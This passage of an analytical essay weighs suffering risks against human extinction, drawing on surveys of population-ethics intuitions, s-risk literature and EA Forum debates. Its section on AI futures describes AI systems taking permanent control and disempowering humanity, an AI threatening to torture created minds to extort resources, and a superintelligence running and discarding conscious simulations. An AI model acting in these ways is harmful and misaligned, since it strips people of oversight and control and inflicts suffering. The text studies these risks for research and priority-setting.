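Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments on such questions with 5,776 people, nearly all of them Americans recruited online. In one, they described a world of 1,000 people, some of them extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it did not. Later experiments varied how intense the feelings were:

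| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy, as if in love | Extremely unhappy, as if tortured | 76% |
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% |
| Mildly happy, with exactly equal intensity | Mildly unhappy | 62% |

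On average, people therefore wanted about three happy people for each tortured one, but only about 1.6 for each suffering one when the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense. In the mild case the most common answer was 51 per cent, so many participants gave happiness and suffering equal weight. Few can have thought that no amount of happiness outweighs torture, because the average answer to the torture question would then have been much closer to 100 per cent.

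A pilot study with 172 people found a far higher ratio. Participants said how many generally happy people a new world would need, alongside ten who generally suffer, before they would press a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, or a hundred happy people for each one who suffers. Participants may have set a higher standard because pressing the button would make them responsible for the suffering. The invented world with ninety good lives and ten terrible ones would meet every average in the table but fall far short of the pilot's median.

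Other experiments in the series did not find the same extra weight on suffering. When participants considered adding one person to a world, they thought an extremely happy person improved it about as much as an extremely unhappy person made it worse. This held whether the world was empty or already had ten billion people. Participants evidently didn't share the procreation asymmetry, since they thought adding a happy person was good rather than neutral.

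Participants also cared about average wellbeing. Given a population of 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable, they tended to prefer adding another 1,000 people who suffered slightly less, because this raised the average. Yet when asked in general terms whether it is good to add such unhappy people, they said it was bad.

Instructions to think carefully made people give more weight to totals. Participants who answered quickly tended to prefer 1,000 people at +100 to 100,000 people at +70, averaging 3.5 on a scale where 4 was neutral. Those who reflected slightly preferred the larger population, averaging 4.2. But even after reflecting, participants tended to favour adding the 1,000 unhappy people.

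The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two outside experts to assess this work. Reinstein reports that one of them, Stijn Bruers, thinks the wording may explain the extra weight on suffering. Participants had to say when a world would be positive overall, and they may have wanted happiness to exceed suffering by a clear margin before calling it positive. If they would also want a clear margin before calling a world negative, they may weigh happiness and suffering equally. This would remove the conflict with the experiments on adding one person, and researchers could test it by asking when a world would be negative overall.

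The other evaluator, who was anonymous, doubts that people have meaningful views about such choices. In one experiment, only 47 per cent of participants recognized that two populations had the same total happiness or unhappiness. The evaluator also objects that an average of very different moral positions may not be anyone's view. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none, so the ratios are best treated as rough and provisional.

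### Does extinction seem uniquely bad?

Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction destroys the whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this with a catastrophe that kills either 80 or 100 per cent of people. They counted a participant as finding extinction uniquely bad if the participant thought going from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80 per cent. Different groups read different versions. The figures cover only people who ranked no catastrophe best and the 100 per cent catastrophe worst, as most did.

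| What participants read | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit's prediction was right for the plain version. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims, and in that respect killing 80 per cent is nearly as bad as killing everyone. The versions about zebras and sterility involve less immediate harm to people, so the loss of the future stands out more, although the sterility result in the US sample could be due to chance.

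By contrast, 86 per cent of a small group of people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause found extinction uniquely bad even in the plain version. They may have thought about the question more carefully than other people, or they may have chosen the cause because they already held this view.

None of the versions described a terrible future. Researchers could also tell participants that survivors' descendants live under permanent tyranny or in constant pain, and ask whether extinction is still the worst outcome. Without that test, the study is only indirect evidence about whether the public thinks some futures are worse than extinction.

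### What the changing answers show

In a blog post about the study, Schubert (2019) concludes that people's views on extinction may be "relatively unstable", partly because the questions are hard and most people have rarely thought about them. But some changes in the answers are reasonable, since learning that the future will be wonderful is a good reason to think extinction worse. The reminder about the long term is more troubling, because it gave people little information they couldn't have worked out for themselves, yet it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Many people's first answers must have left out something they cared about once they noticed it.

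Scope insensitivity, the tendency to neglect the size of a problem, is another reason for doubt. In a well-known study that Caviola and colleagues cite, people would pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. When Caviola and colleagues asked about whole civilizations, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. For unhappy people, the preference for the smaller population grew stronger as the numbers rose. Some participants worried about overcrowding, although they had been told to assume there was none. If this pattern is a mistake, it makes very large futures look worse than they are, because people keep counting added misery after they have stopped counting added happiness.

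Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may replace a hard question about a population with an easier one about a single life. As evidence, they report that participants gave almost the same answer when considering what share of people must be happy as when considering what share of one person's time must be happy. If people do judge worlds this way, they will make the same mistakes about worlds that they make about single lives. For example, someone who pictures a powerless life as miserable will picture a powerless world that way too. Someone who underestimates how bad agony is will also underestimate how bad a world with a lot of it would be.

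More careful thought about scale may not change what people want done, though. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's top priority. The median answer was 20 per cent. Among people who had first considered the death of everyone in a city of a million, it was 9.5 per cent. But both groups gave preventing extinction about the same priority over issues such as health care and education, so people's priorities probably don't depend much on their stated thresholds.

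This is a reason to distrust a strong feeling that some imagined world is worse than extinction, and equally a feeling that extinction must be worse than any world. It is safer to state how many lives there are, how good or bad each one is and how much weight suffering gets, but we still need a basis for choosing that weight. If we take it from the question about mild feelings of equal intensity, where suffering counted about 1.6 times as much as happiness, the world of ninety good lives and ten terrible ones is worth about +10. If we take it from the question about love and torture, where suffering counted about three times as much, the same world is worth about −60.

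## Which AI futures the evidence reaches

The sceptical argument assumes that bad AI futures resemble the lives that outsiders have judged too pessimistically. This can't be true of all of them, because writers on AI describe everything from comfortable dependence to deliberate torture. Four scenarios cover most of that range:

- AI systems keep humans alive but powerless.
- AI makes a tyranny permanent.
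- Digital minds, meaning conscious computer programs, suffer as a by-product of useful work.
- Someone uses AI to inflict suffering on purpose.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) sorts suffering risks (s-risks) by their cause. Incidental s-risks are unintended consequences of pursuing some large-scale goal, agential ones come from deliberate harm, and natural ones arise without anyone's intervention. The suffering of digital workers would be incidental, and torture would be agential. The cause matters here because a torturer has a reason to stop victims from getting used to their suffering, while someone who causes suffering unintentionally has no such reason.

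### Humans who are safe but powerless

The LessWrong post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) argues that humanity's permanent disempowerment is likely if companies soon build AI that can develop new technology without human help. In that future, AIs would take almost all of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach and leave humanity a tiny share. People could live very well on it but would never have the resources to become as capable as the AIs in charge.

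The post also explains why the AIs might not mistreat humans. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers want something from them, and the suffering is a side effect of getting it. Superintelligent AIs would want nothing from humans, so they would have no such reason to keep them in bad conditions. The AIs would need to care about humans only slightly, perhaps as much as we would care about a civilization of octopuses that we could preserve safely while giving up almost nothing.

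Commenters on the post were less confident. One pointed to humanity's record with indigenous peoples and extinct species. Another thought the balance was very fragile, because AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out. People who are useless to AIs are protected from exploitation, but they could still be neglected or harmed for being in the way. These are good reasons to doubt that the comfortable version would last, but they don't show that it would be bad to live in.

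Of the four futures, this one is the most like life on dialysis. The loss is lasting, but it leaves people free to think about other things. They would have their friends and families, and probably better medical care than any patient has today. The AIs would decide whether anyone could leave or die, and people could not hope to regain control. The lack of hope might not prevent them from adapting, since people whose bowel surgery was permanent were more satisfied than those who could hope for a reversal. Outsiders who imagine these lives as miserable are therefore probably too pessimistic.

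The comparison has limits, because the patients lived in societies run by other people. No study shows how people feel when nobody of their kind can influence anything important. The closest precedents are groups that lost power while society carried on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how humans might slowly lose influence to AI. When Kulveit posted it, Matthew Barnett suggested in a comment that a peaceful loss of power could be good from an impartial point of view. His main example was the aristocracy, whose influence declined with the industrial revolution, a change few people now regret. But most of the people who don't regret it are descendants of those who gained. The aristocrats also lost power to other humans, who still needed to get along with them.

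A dislike of being kept as a pet might be a poor guide to how life as an AI's pet would feel. *If you're not supposed to end up as a pet of the AI, …*, a comment on LessWrong, considers the theory that human values are a collection of drives left over from evolution. Our ancestors were never pets of an AI, so any aversion to it would have to come from experience of powerful humans. Human masters usually wanted labour or obedience, and an instinct suited to them might mislead us about an AI that wants nothing from us. This argument doesn't apply to people who value freedom for its own sake, because their objection is not a prediction about how the pets would feel.

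### A tyranny that AI makes permanent

Past tyrannies have ended when rulers died, soldiers refused orders or other countries invaded. AI could make such endings less likely by watching everyone, replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons and continuing to enforce a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. Such a regime might not need superintelligent AI. 80,000 Hours lists better governance of advanced AI among the ways to stop dictators from misusing it.

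In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), David Althaus and colleagues use North Korea to illustrate how much suffering a totalitarian state can cause without killing millions. Most of its 26 million people are extremely poor, and nearly half are malnourished. The state indoctrinates them from early childhood, restricts their movement and access to information, and sends dissenters to camps where torture is standard practice. They describe the lives of the vast majority as "filled with misery".

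That description is an outsider's inference from the conditions, since nobody can freely survey North Koreans at home. The sceptical argument applies to inferences of this kind. But the conditions include hunger, which people who have eaten tend to underrate, so the description isn't obviously too bleak.

How well people could adapt would depend on what the regime did to them. Average wellbeing varies greatly under authoritarian governments. People can probably get used to censorship or a ban on travel, but arrests without warning would be much harder to get used to. Family life would continue, though informers could make it dangerous to speak openly even at home.

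A permanent worldwide regime would leave people with less hope and fewer ways to escape than any tyranny so far. Frederick Douglass thought that only the hope of freedom had kept him from killing himself, and people who knew their regime was permanent would not have that hope. The bowel surgery patients seem to have benefited from knowing that their condition would not change, but their condition was bearable. Nobody could flee a worldwide regime, and a state that watched everyone could also prevent suicides.

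Outsiders could therefore be too pessimistic about ordinary subjects and too optimistic about those in the camps. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 98 of every 100 subjects have lives that outsiders value at −1 but are really worth +1. The other two are in camps, and outsiders value their lives at −20 when they are really worth −60. The outsiders' total is −98 − 40 = −138, and the corrected total is 98 − 120 = −22. Someone who adds up wellbeing would still prefer an empty world, but now only because of the camps. With one prisoner per hundred instead of two, the corrected total would be 99 − 60 = +39.

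This makes the size of the camps more important than the lack of elections, at least for someone who judges by wellbeing alone. A general impression of a "dystopia" is therefore a poor basis for comparing it with extinction.

### Digital minds that suffer as a by-product

In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) describe four possible futures, based on whether AI systems are conscious and whether society believes they are. The worst, in their view, is the one in which AI systems are conscious but society believes they are not. People might then inflict suffering on a scale never seen before, possibly more than animals endure in farming, industry and research.

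They think current AI systems are probably not conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether any could be. On one view, it doesn't matter what a mind is made of. On another, only living things can be conscious, which would make this scenario impossible. No reliable test for consciousness exists, and a developer who wanted to avoid regulation would have a motive to hide any evidence of it.

If digital minds can suffer, their position would be much closer to that of farm animals than to that of the powerless humans. The argument that AIs would have no reason to mistreat useless humans implies that useful minds are the ones at risk. In another scenario, described by Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent AI might run conscious simulations of people to study human psychology and discard them once it had learned what it needed. It would have to weigh the simulations against other uses of the computing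 power, and would cause only as much suffering as its purpose required, but it would have no reason to cause less.

The sceptical argument assumes that people judge a bad life by imagining themselves living it. They are unlikely to do this for something they think has no feelings. Someone who regards a conscious program as a tool will count its suffering as zero, rather than picture its life too bleakly or too cheerfully. This error could be larger than any found in the studies of patients.

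People might also make the opposite mistake, hearing a program complain and imagining human misery where there is no experience. Fernandez and colleagues rank the future in which society wrongly believes that AI is conscious as the second worst, partly because protecting programs that feel nothing could leave humans and animals worse off.

Operators who didn't believe in the minds' suffering would have no reason to provide care or company. They would also decide whether a mind could stop running. A program's suffering might end sooner than an animal's because programs are easy to delete, but operators could just as easily copy the program a million times.

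### Why human adaptation says little about digital minds

People's moods tend to recover after a lasting change because of how human brains work and how people live. A digital mind might have nothing similar. A program built for one task might be unable to shift its attention, have no other interests to take up and know nobody who could help.

A detailed copy of a human brain is the best candidate for adaptation because it would start out with human mood regulation. But adaptation takes time, perhaps up to a year for a new locked-in patient's wellbeing to settle. If an operator restarted a copy from the same saved state every morning, it would never get past its first day, even if the operator repeated that day for a thousand years. Many of the copied workers in Robin Hanson's imagined future last only minutes or hours, so they would also have too little time to adapt. However, if the operator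 saved the original when it was rested and cheerful, every copy would begin in that mood.

Developers could also remove the ability to adapt, perhaps without intending to. Dissatisfaction gives a mind a reason to correct its mistakes, so a mind that gets used to failing might perform less well. If developers kept whichever version performed best, they might select minds whose distress never fades.

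Designers could equally build minds that are content. A designer who understood how a digital mind produced its moods could raise its usual mood, or replace pain with a painless error signal. Checking the same kind of calculation for a million hours would be torment for most people, but a mind made for the job might love it. If it did, people who judged its life by imagining themselves in its place would be far too pessimistic.

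A mind that has always enjoyed its work has given up nothing, unlike the fox in the fable, who stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach. Its contentment is therefore not an adaptive preference, though some people would dismiss it as one. One can still object that it is wrong to create a being that is happy to serve, but that objection concerns what the designers did and doesn't show that the being's life is bad for it.

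It would also be hard to find out whether such a mind was content. Patients' own reports are the main evidence that outsiders misjudge their lives. A developer can train a program to say that it is content whatever it feels, or even if it feels nothing, so its reports would be weaker evidence. Without independent evidence about how the program works, the human studies give no reason to think that digital minds would be better or worse off than we would otherwise suppose.

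### Suffering inflicted on purpose

Althaus distinguishes two motives for deliberate cruelty. Sadists enjoy making others suffer, while fanatics may think making wrongdoers suffer is morally good, and may count everyone outside their ideology as a wrongdoer. AI could give either group the means to inflict suffering on a huge scale, perhaps without end.

Althaus and colleagues used to consider such scenarios far-fetched, and they carried out a survey to see how many people hold the attitudes behind them. They questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their criteria for inclusion. They counted people as holding a worrying view only if they gave all three of these answers:

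1. They agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
2. They chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain.
3. They said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan wished to create hell, as did between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. This wish was moderately correlated with both sadism and fanaticism.

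These figures are weak evidence of what people would really do. The questions were abstract, the online samples were not representative, and almost two-thirds of the people questioned are missing from the analysis. Many participants also contradicted themselves across questions, which is why the researchers required three consistent answers. People who are comfortable when they answer probably underestimate the pain they are prescribing, and some might change their minds if they understood it better.

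Threats can also lead to deliberate suffering, even if no one wants it for its own sake. An AI that doesn't care about people could demand resources from one that does by threatening to create minds and torture them. If the caring AI refused, the other might carry out the threat to make its later threats credible. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that fanatics' threats may be more credible than their promises, which would make peaceful bargains with them harder to reach.

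Adaptation offers the victims little protection. A torturer who notices that a prisoner is getting used to one method can switch to another, and an AI that monitored the victim's brain could do so at once. A verse of the Quran describes a hell that prevents adaptation in a similar way, by replacing burnt skin with fresh skin so that the damned keep feeling the punishment. Althaus and colleagues, who quote the verse, stress that Christianity and Islam both reserve such judgment for God, and that most believers would consider a human attempt at it blasphemous.

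The victims would receive no care and have no reason to hope, and their tormentors could stop them from dying. The victims would have almost nothing that helped the patients in the studies. Comfortable outsiders are therefore likely to underestimate how bad these lives would be.

### Where outsiders probably err

The table treats ordinary subjects of a tyranny and its prisoners separately, because the likely errors run in opposite directions.

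| Whose life | Could they adapt? | Care, company and hope | Way out | Outsiders' likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but powerless humans | Probably, because the loss leaves their attention free | Good care and company, but no hope of regaining power | The AIs decide | Too pessimistic about how life feels |
| Ordinary subjects of a permanent tyranny | Partly, but hunger and random arrests are hard to get used to | Families remain, care varies, little hope | No free country to flee to | Often too pessimistic, but not about hunger or terror |
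| Prisoners of that tyranny | Hardly, under torture or with nothing to do | Almost none | Guards can prevent escape and suicide | Too optimistic |
| Digital workers | Depends on how designers build and run them | None if operators think they feel nothing | The operator decides | Far too optimistic if they overlook real suffering, otherwise unknown |
| Victims of deliberate cruelty | Hardly, because the tormentor can prevent it | None | The tormentor can prevent death | Too optimistic |

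Researchers have shown that outsiders are too pessimistic about some kinds of lives. Only the first row closely matches those lives, and the second matches them partly. The entries for prisoners and victims of cruelty rely on experiments with mild pain, so they are less certain than the dialysis result, though no comparable evidence supports the opposite conclusion. The entry for digital workers relies on reasoning about how such minds might be built, because nobody has any to study.

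### Are suffering risks terrible by definition?

A defender of work on suffering risks could reply that the evidence about adaptation doesn't apply, because suffering risks involve severe suffering by definition. A future in which people adapted and lived tolerable lives would not count as one. On this view, studies of dialysis patients cannot show that suffering risks are overrated.

This is correct, and it is why LessWrong's table puts humans kept as pets outside the category. But people can still be wrong about which futures meet the definition, just as a doctor can be wrong about how large a dose is fatal. Someone has to judge whether a permanent tyranny, for example, would involve severe suffering on a vast scale, and people often make that judgment by imagining life under it.

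The definitions also differ in whether the suffering has to be severe. LessWrong's definition requires "intense suffering", but *S-risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, requires only suffering on an astronomical scale. Suppose 10²⁵ people each live a happy life except for ten hours of headaches. That comes to 10²⁶ hours of pain, billions of times the total number of hours all humans have lived so far. Taken literally, the looser definition would cover this future, though hardly anyone would prefer extinction to it.

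Another term on LessWrong, "hyperexistential risk", means a risk of fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. The definition includes the comparison with death but doesn't specify what makes a fate worse. For someone who would rather die than live without freedom, a painless dystopia could be a hyperexistential risk without being a suffering risk.

### How people use the label

The objection would largely succeed if people used "s-risk" only for futures of extreme suffering, but they sometimes use it more widely. Alex Towell's blog post *The Policy* (2025) sums up an s-risk as "we survive, but wish we hadn't". Its main example, an AI that keeps humans in states of controlled suffering, fits the strict definition. But Towell also applies the label to humans who remain "functional" without flourishing, which could describe many people alive today.

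Posts on the discussion sites are similarly mixed. LessWrong lists 27 posts from 2025 and 2026 under the label. Just under half of the titles concern suffering, pain, hell or evil, or announce courses, fellowships and fundraisers. The rest are more varied. One, from January 2025, is a request for scenarios in which an aligned AI "actually helps humanity, but many/most people don't like it", an outcome far milder than severe suffering.

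The EA Forum's list includes *Digital Minds Must Be Protected from Torture* (November 2025), which clearly belongs there. It also includes *The Front-Running Catastrophe* (February 2026), about stable totalitarianism, which belongs there only if the regime causes suffering on a vast scale. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020) had already given stable, global totalitarianism as an example of a dystopia that would involve astronomical suffering.

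A listing is weak evidence of what anyone believes, because people also use labels to group related topics. The person who asked about the unpopular AI may not have thought it would cause an s-risk. The LessWrong discussion provides clearer evidence. One commenter there preferred sudden death to a world where AI had made human skills a commodity. Someone else classified that worry as a mixture of s-risk and "w-risk", the risk of a "weirdtopia", although the complaint had nothing to do with pain.

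Many people who worry about futures in which humans are powerless don't call them s-risks. *Levels of Doom* lists disempowerment alongside extinction as a form of doom, though it notes that not everyone finds disempowerment undesirable. So "s-risk" hasn't generally come to mean any bad future, and the reply to the objection from definition only partly succeeds.

The sceptical argument doesn't depend on the term s-risk, though. In one online exchange about AI policy, a commenter who didn't use the term called human extinction preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state. Evidence about ordinary life under tyranny bears on that comparison. Such comparisons may be becoming more relevant. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* gives concern about how the US is governed as one possible reason for the shift towards other risks, and that concern is more about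 power than torture.

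## Weighing suffering risks against extinction risks

Correcting a judgment about how bad a future would be is not enough to decide what to work on, because that also depends on how likely the future is and how much anyone can change its probability. If a project moves probability *p* from outcome A to outcome B, its expected gain is *p* × (value of B − value of A). Comparing A with extinction therefore matters directly only if extinction is one of the two outcomes.

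### A worked example

Suppose extinction is worth 0. If humanity survives, there is an 80 per cent chance of a good future worth +100, a 15 per cent chance of a constrained future worth −50 and a 5 per cent chance of a future of extreme suffering worth −1,000. These numbers are all invented. On average, survival is worth 80 − 7.5 − 50 = 22.5, so it is better than extinction.

Now suppose outsiders have pictured the constrained future too bleakly, and it is really worth +20. Suppose they have also underestimated how bad extreme suffering is, and the future containing it is really worth −2,000.

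| | Good (80%) | Constrained (15%) | Extreme suffering (5%) | Average value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As outsiders see it | +100 | −50 | −1,000 | 22.5 |
| Constrained future corrected | +100 | +20 | −1,000 | 33 |
| Both corrected | +100 | +20 | −2,000 | −17 |

The correction for extreme suffering lowers the value of survival by 50, while the correction for the constrained future raises it by only 10.5, even though extreme suffering is only a third as likely. Someone can therefore fully accept the sceptical argument about constrained futures and still end up valuing survival less than before. The two corrections would cancel out if the chance of extreme suffering were about 1 per cent.

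The next table gives the gain from moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another.

| Change | No corrections | Constrained future corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| From extinction to average survival | 0.225 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| From constrained to good | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| From extreme suffering to good | 11 | 11 | 21 |

Correcting only the estimated value of the constrained future makes preventing extinction more valuable and preventing a constrained future less valuable, as the sceptical argument implies. But preventing the constrained future still gains more than twice as much per point of risk removed (0.8 against 0.33), because that future, though now rated better than extinction, is still much worse than a good one. Extinction should come first only if it is easier to prevent. For example, if the same money could remove either three points of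 extinction risk or one point of the risk of a constrained future, the first would gain 0.99 and the second 0.8.

### How likely suffering risks are

The example depends heavily on the 5 per cent chance of extreme suffering. Suppose that chance is lower and the chance of good futures rises by the same amount. With both corrections, survival then breaks even at about 4.2 per cent and is worth 67 at 1 per cent.

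Forecasters have at least tried to estimate the chance of extinction. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) cites about 4 per cent this century from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 per cent from a survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16 per cent covers all existential risks, not only extinction.

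Individual opinions vary far more. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought AI was about 90 per cent likely to wipe out life on Earth this century unless governments stopped its development. Fin Moorhouse thought the extinction of intelligent life from Earth was much less than 1 per cent likely. Much of this gap arises because Moorhouse counted surviving AI systems as intelligent life and Colbourn did not.

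There are no comparable forecasts for suffering risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* concedes that nobody can calculate the probability precisely but argues that it is too high to ignore. One reason is that many separate developments could lead to vast suffering. Even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, factory farming on a huge scale or a cruel dictatorship could still cause it. To use invented numbers again, if ten independent developments each had a 0.5 per cent chance of causing vast suffering, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 5 per cent. The other main reason is that cruelty, indifference and natural processes have all caused enormous suffering before.

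These are good reasons not to treat the probability as zero. But they don't show whether it is 5 per cent or 0.05 per cent, and which priorities to choose may depend on that difference. The routes are also unlikely to be independent, because a stable and humane world government might block most of them at once, and a world war might make several more likely.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) assumes, for modelling purposes, a one in ten million chance of a long, miserable future. The figure in the worked example is 500,000 times as high. Neither figure is a measurement, and we have no record of similar cases from which to derive one.

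Even a good estimate of the chance of astronomical suffering could not serve directly as the probability of the −1,000 outcome in the example, because it would also count futures in which far more beings are happy than suffer.

### Putting suffering first

People may prioritize suffering risks because they expect a bad future or because they give suffering extra weight. Many of them expect the future to be better than the present, so their main reason is the extra weight. Tobias Baumann, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues in *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) that the worst futures could contain so much more suffering than the others that they deserve special attention even if unlikely. In the worked example, likewise, a future with a 5 per cent chance accounts for most of the expected harm.

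Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, reaches a similar priority without adding up values. He starts from the ethics of risk, which asks when people may expose others to danger. It seems right to drive a little less cautiously than usual to get an injured person to hospital and spare them chronic pain, even though this slightly increases the risk to pedestrians, but wrong to impose the same risk just to intensify someone's pleasure. Knutsson calls the added pleasure a pure benefit, meaning one that does not reduce anything bad.

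On this account, a risk is especially hard to justify if the possible harm is great, the people exposed to it have not consented, and the benefit is pure and goes to someone else. Knutsson thinks all these conditions hold when we secure a vast future for the sake of the happiness it may contain. A wonderful future and a terrible one would contain different people, so the victims in the terrible future would never have had a chance of living in the wonderful one. This counts against the reply that the gamble could be fair to future people because they face a chance of happiness as well as a risk of agony.

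Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least not increase it. He does not regard the absence of future happiness as a disaster, just as he would not regard a lifeless planet as one.

An obvious objection is that preventing extinction is more than a pure benefit, because it also saves billions of living people from an early death. Knutsson accepts that these deaths matter and would treat them like any other involuntary mass death, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million. But his condition on how to prevent them is very demanding, because anything that keeps people alive, including ordinary medicine, may lead to suffering among their descendants.

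The argument also seems to count against having children. Parents can reply that the child who might suffer is the same child who might be happy, whereas alternative far futures would contain different people. Knutsson might still call the child's happiness a pure benefit, but most people think a good chance of a happy life can justify a small risk of a terrible one.

If Knutsson is right, correcting estimates of how good a constrained future would be would make little difference to priorities. Some people's lives may be better than outsiders think, but that would not justify exposing other people to a risk of agony.

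### Improving the future instead of securing survival

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which we survive is about as important as making survival more likely. He values the future on a scale where 0 is extinction and 1 is roughly the best future we could realistically achieve. The future's expected value is the chance of surviving this century, *S*, times the average value of the future if we survive, *F*.

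Suppose *S* is 80 per cent and *F* is 10 per cent, which is close to MacAskill's view. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

These figures measure how much is at stake rather than how much anyone can achieve. They also depend on survival being likely. If *S* were 10 per cent and *F* were 50 per cent, guaranteeing survival would add 45 percentage points, and perfecting the future would add only 5. MacAskill concedes that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

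MacAskill also uses "surviving" in an unusual sense. If AI systems took over permanently and created almost nothing of value, he would count this as a failure to survive, even if humans lived on. Humans kept as pets by a superintelligent AI might have lives well worth living, but their future would still score close to 0 because it falls far short of the best one. Someone who uses this scale can have a strong reason to prevent a constrained future without thinking its inhabitants would be better off dead.

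Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), written with Phil Trammell, adds a reason to value survival less than the simple model suggests. A world that narrowly avoids catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways too. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The expected value of *F* is then 10 per cent. But if somebody's work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run, and the expected value of *F* falls to 1.9 per cent.

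The model assumes that *F* is positive. If the average surviving future were worse than extinction, making survival more likely would do harm. In reply to a reader, MacAskill accepted that the future is more likely to be bad on balance in worlds where someone has reduced existential risk.

MacAskill estimates that, given uncertainty about ethics, bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good things. If the −1,000 in the worked example counts suffering and happiness equally, survival would be better than extinction only if the chance of extreme suffering were below about 2 per cent with a weight of four, or below 0.9 per cent with a weight of ten.

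He still suspects that making good futures better generally deserves priority over reducing suffering risks. He expects missed opportunities for good to be more common than the creation of terrible things, and he thinks suffering risks are hard to reduce. But he says he is far from certain.

### Putting extinction first, and the Existential Choices debate

During *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum asked readers whether the next person or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of our extinction or by increasing the value of futures in which we survive. Many explained their votes in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025).

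Few supporters of work to prevent extinction argued that the future was sure to be wonderful, but more doubted that anyone could improve it. One thought that improving the future was probably the more important goal but much harder to achieve. Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate, noted that a future that seemed ideal a century ago might seem bad to us today. He was therefore uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists, a goal that more moral views would support.

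In the symposium, Andreas Mogensen added that extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of better values or institutions may fade over the centuries. On this view, work on the quality of the future has lasting effects only if something soon fixes the course of events. MacAskill replied that this is more likely than extinction this century, for example because AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. The disagreement also matters for judgments about tyranny, since a dictatorship that would collapse within decades threatens the long-run future much less than one that AI could preserve.

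They also discussed which problem other people will address. MacAskill argued that most people already want to avoid dying, so society will spend more on preventing extinction as the danger becomes clearer. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. Tremlett doubted that a figure officials use for much smaller decisions can be applied to a catastrophe of this size.

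The debate also had a problem with its definition of extinction. Its organizers defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so it would not count as extinction if AI killed every human but survived. William Kiely ignored that definition when voting. Owen Cotton-Barratt classed most work against AI takeover as improving the future, and voted accordingly. Two people whose top priority was stopping AI from killing everyone could therefore vote on opposite sides, which makes the votes a poor guide to how people rank a bad future against human extinction.

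Others questioned whether survival was good. Zach Groff thought its expected value was positive, but not robustly so. Another voter, John Salter, thought the far future was bad on average and that preventing extinction therefore made things worse.

### Can anyone reduce suffering risks?

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes work on suffering risks as mostly research into the technologies, institutions and values that could make those risks worse. Researchers get little feedback on whether this work helps, because nobody can count the futures of extreme suffering it has prevented.

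Some people who have led work on suffering risks now doubt that they can tell whether it helps. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in early 2025. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, he wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that we are "clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce suffering risks, meaning that we cannot tell whether they reduce or increase expected suffering. The centre's *Summer Update 2025* reports that its interim research director, Mia Taylor, left later that year for Forethought because she expected to do more good working on other long-term priorities. Both were well placed to judge the work's prospects, though their decisions do not prove that it is hopeless.

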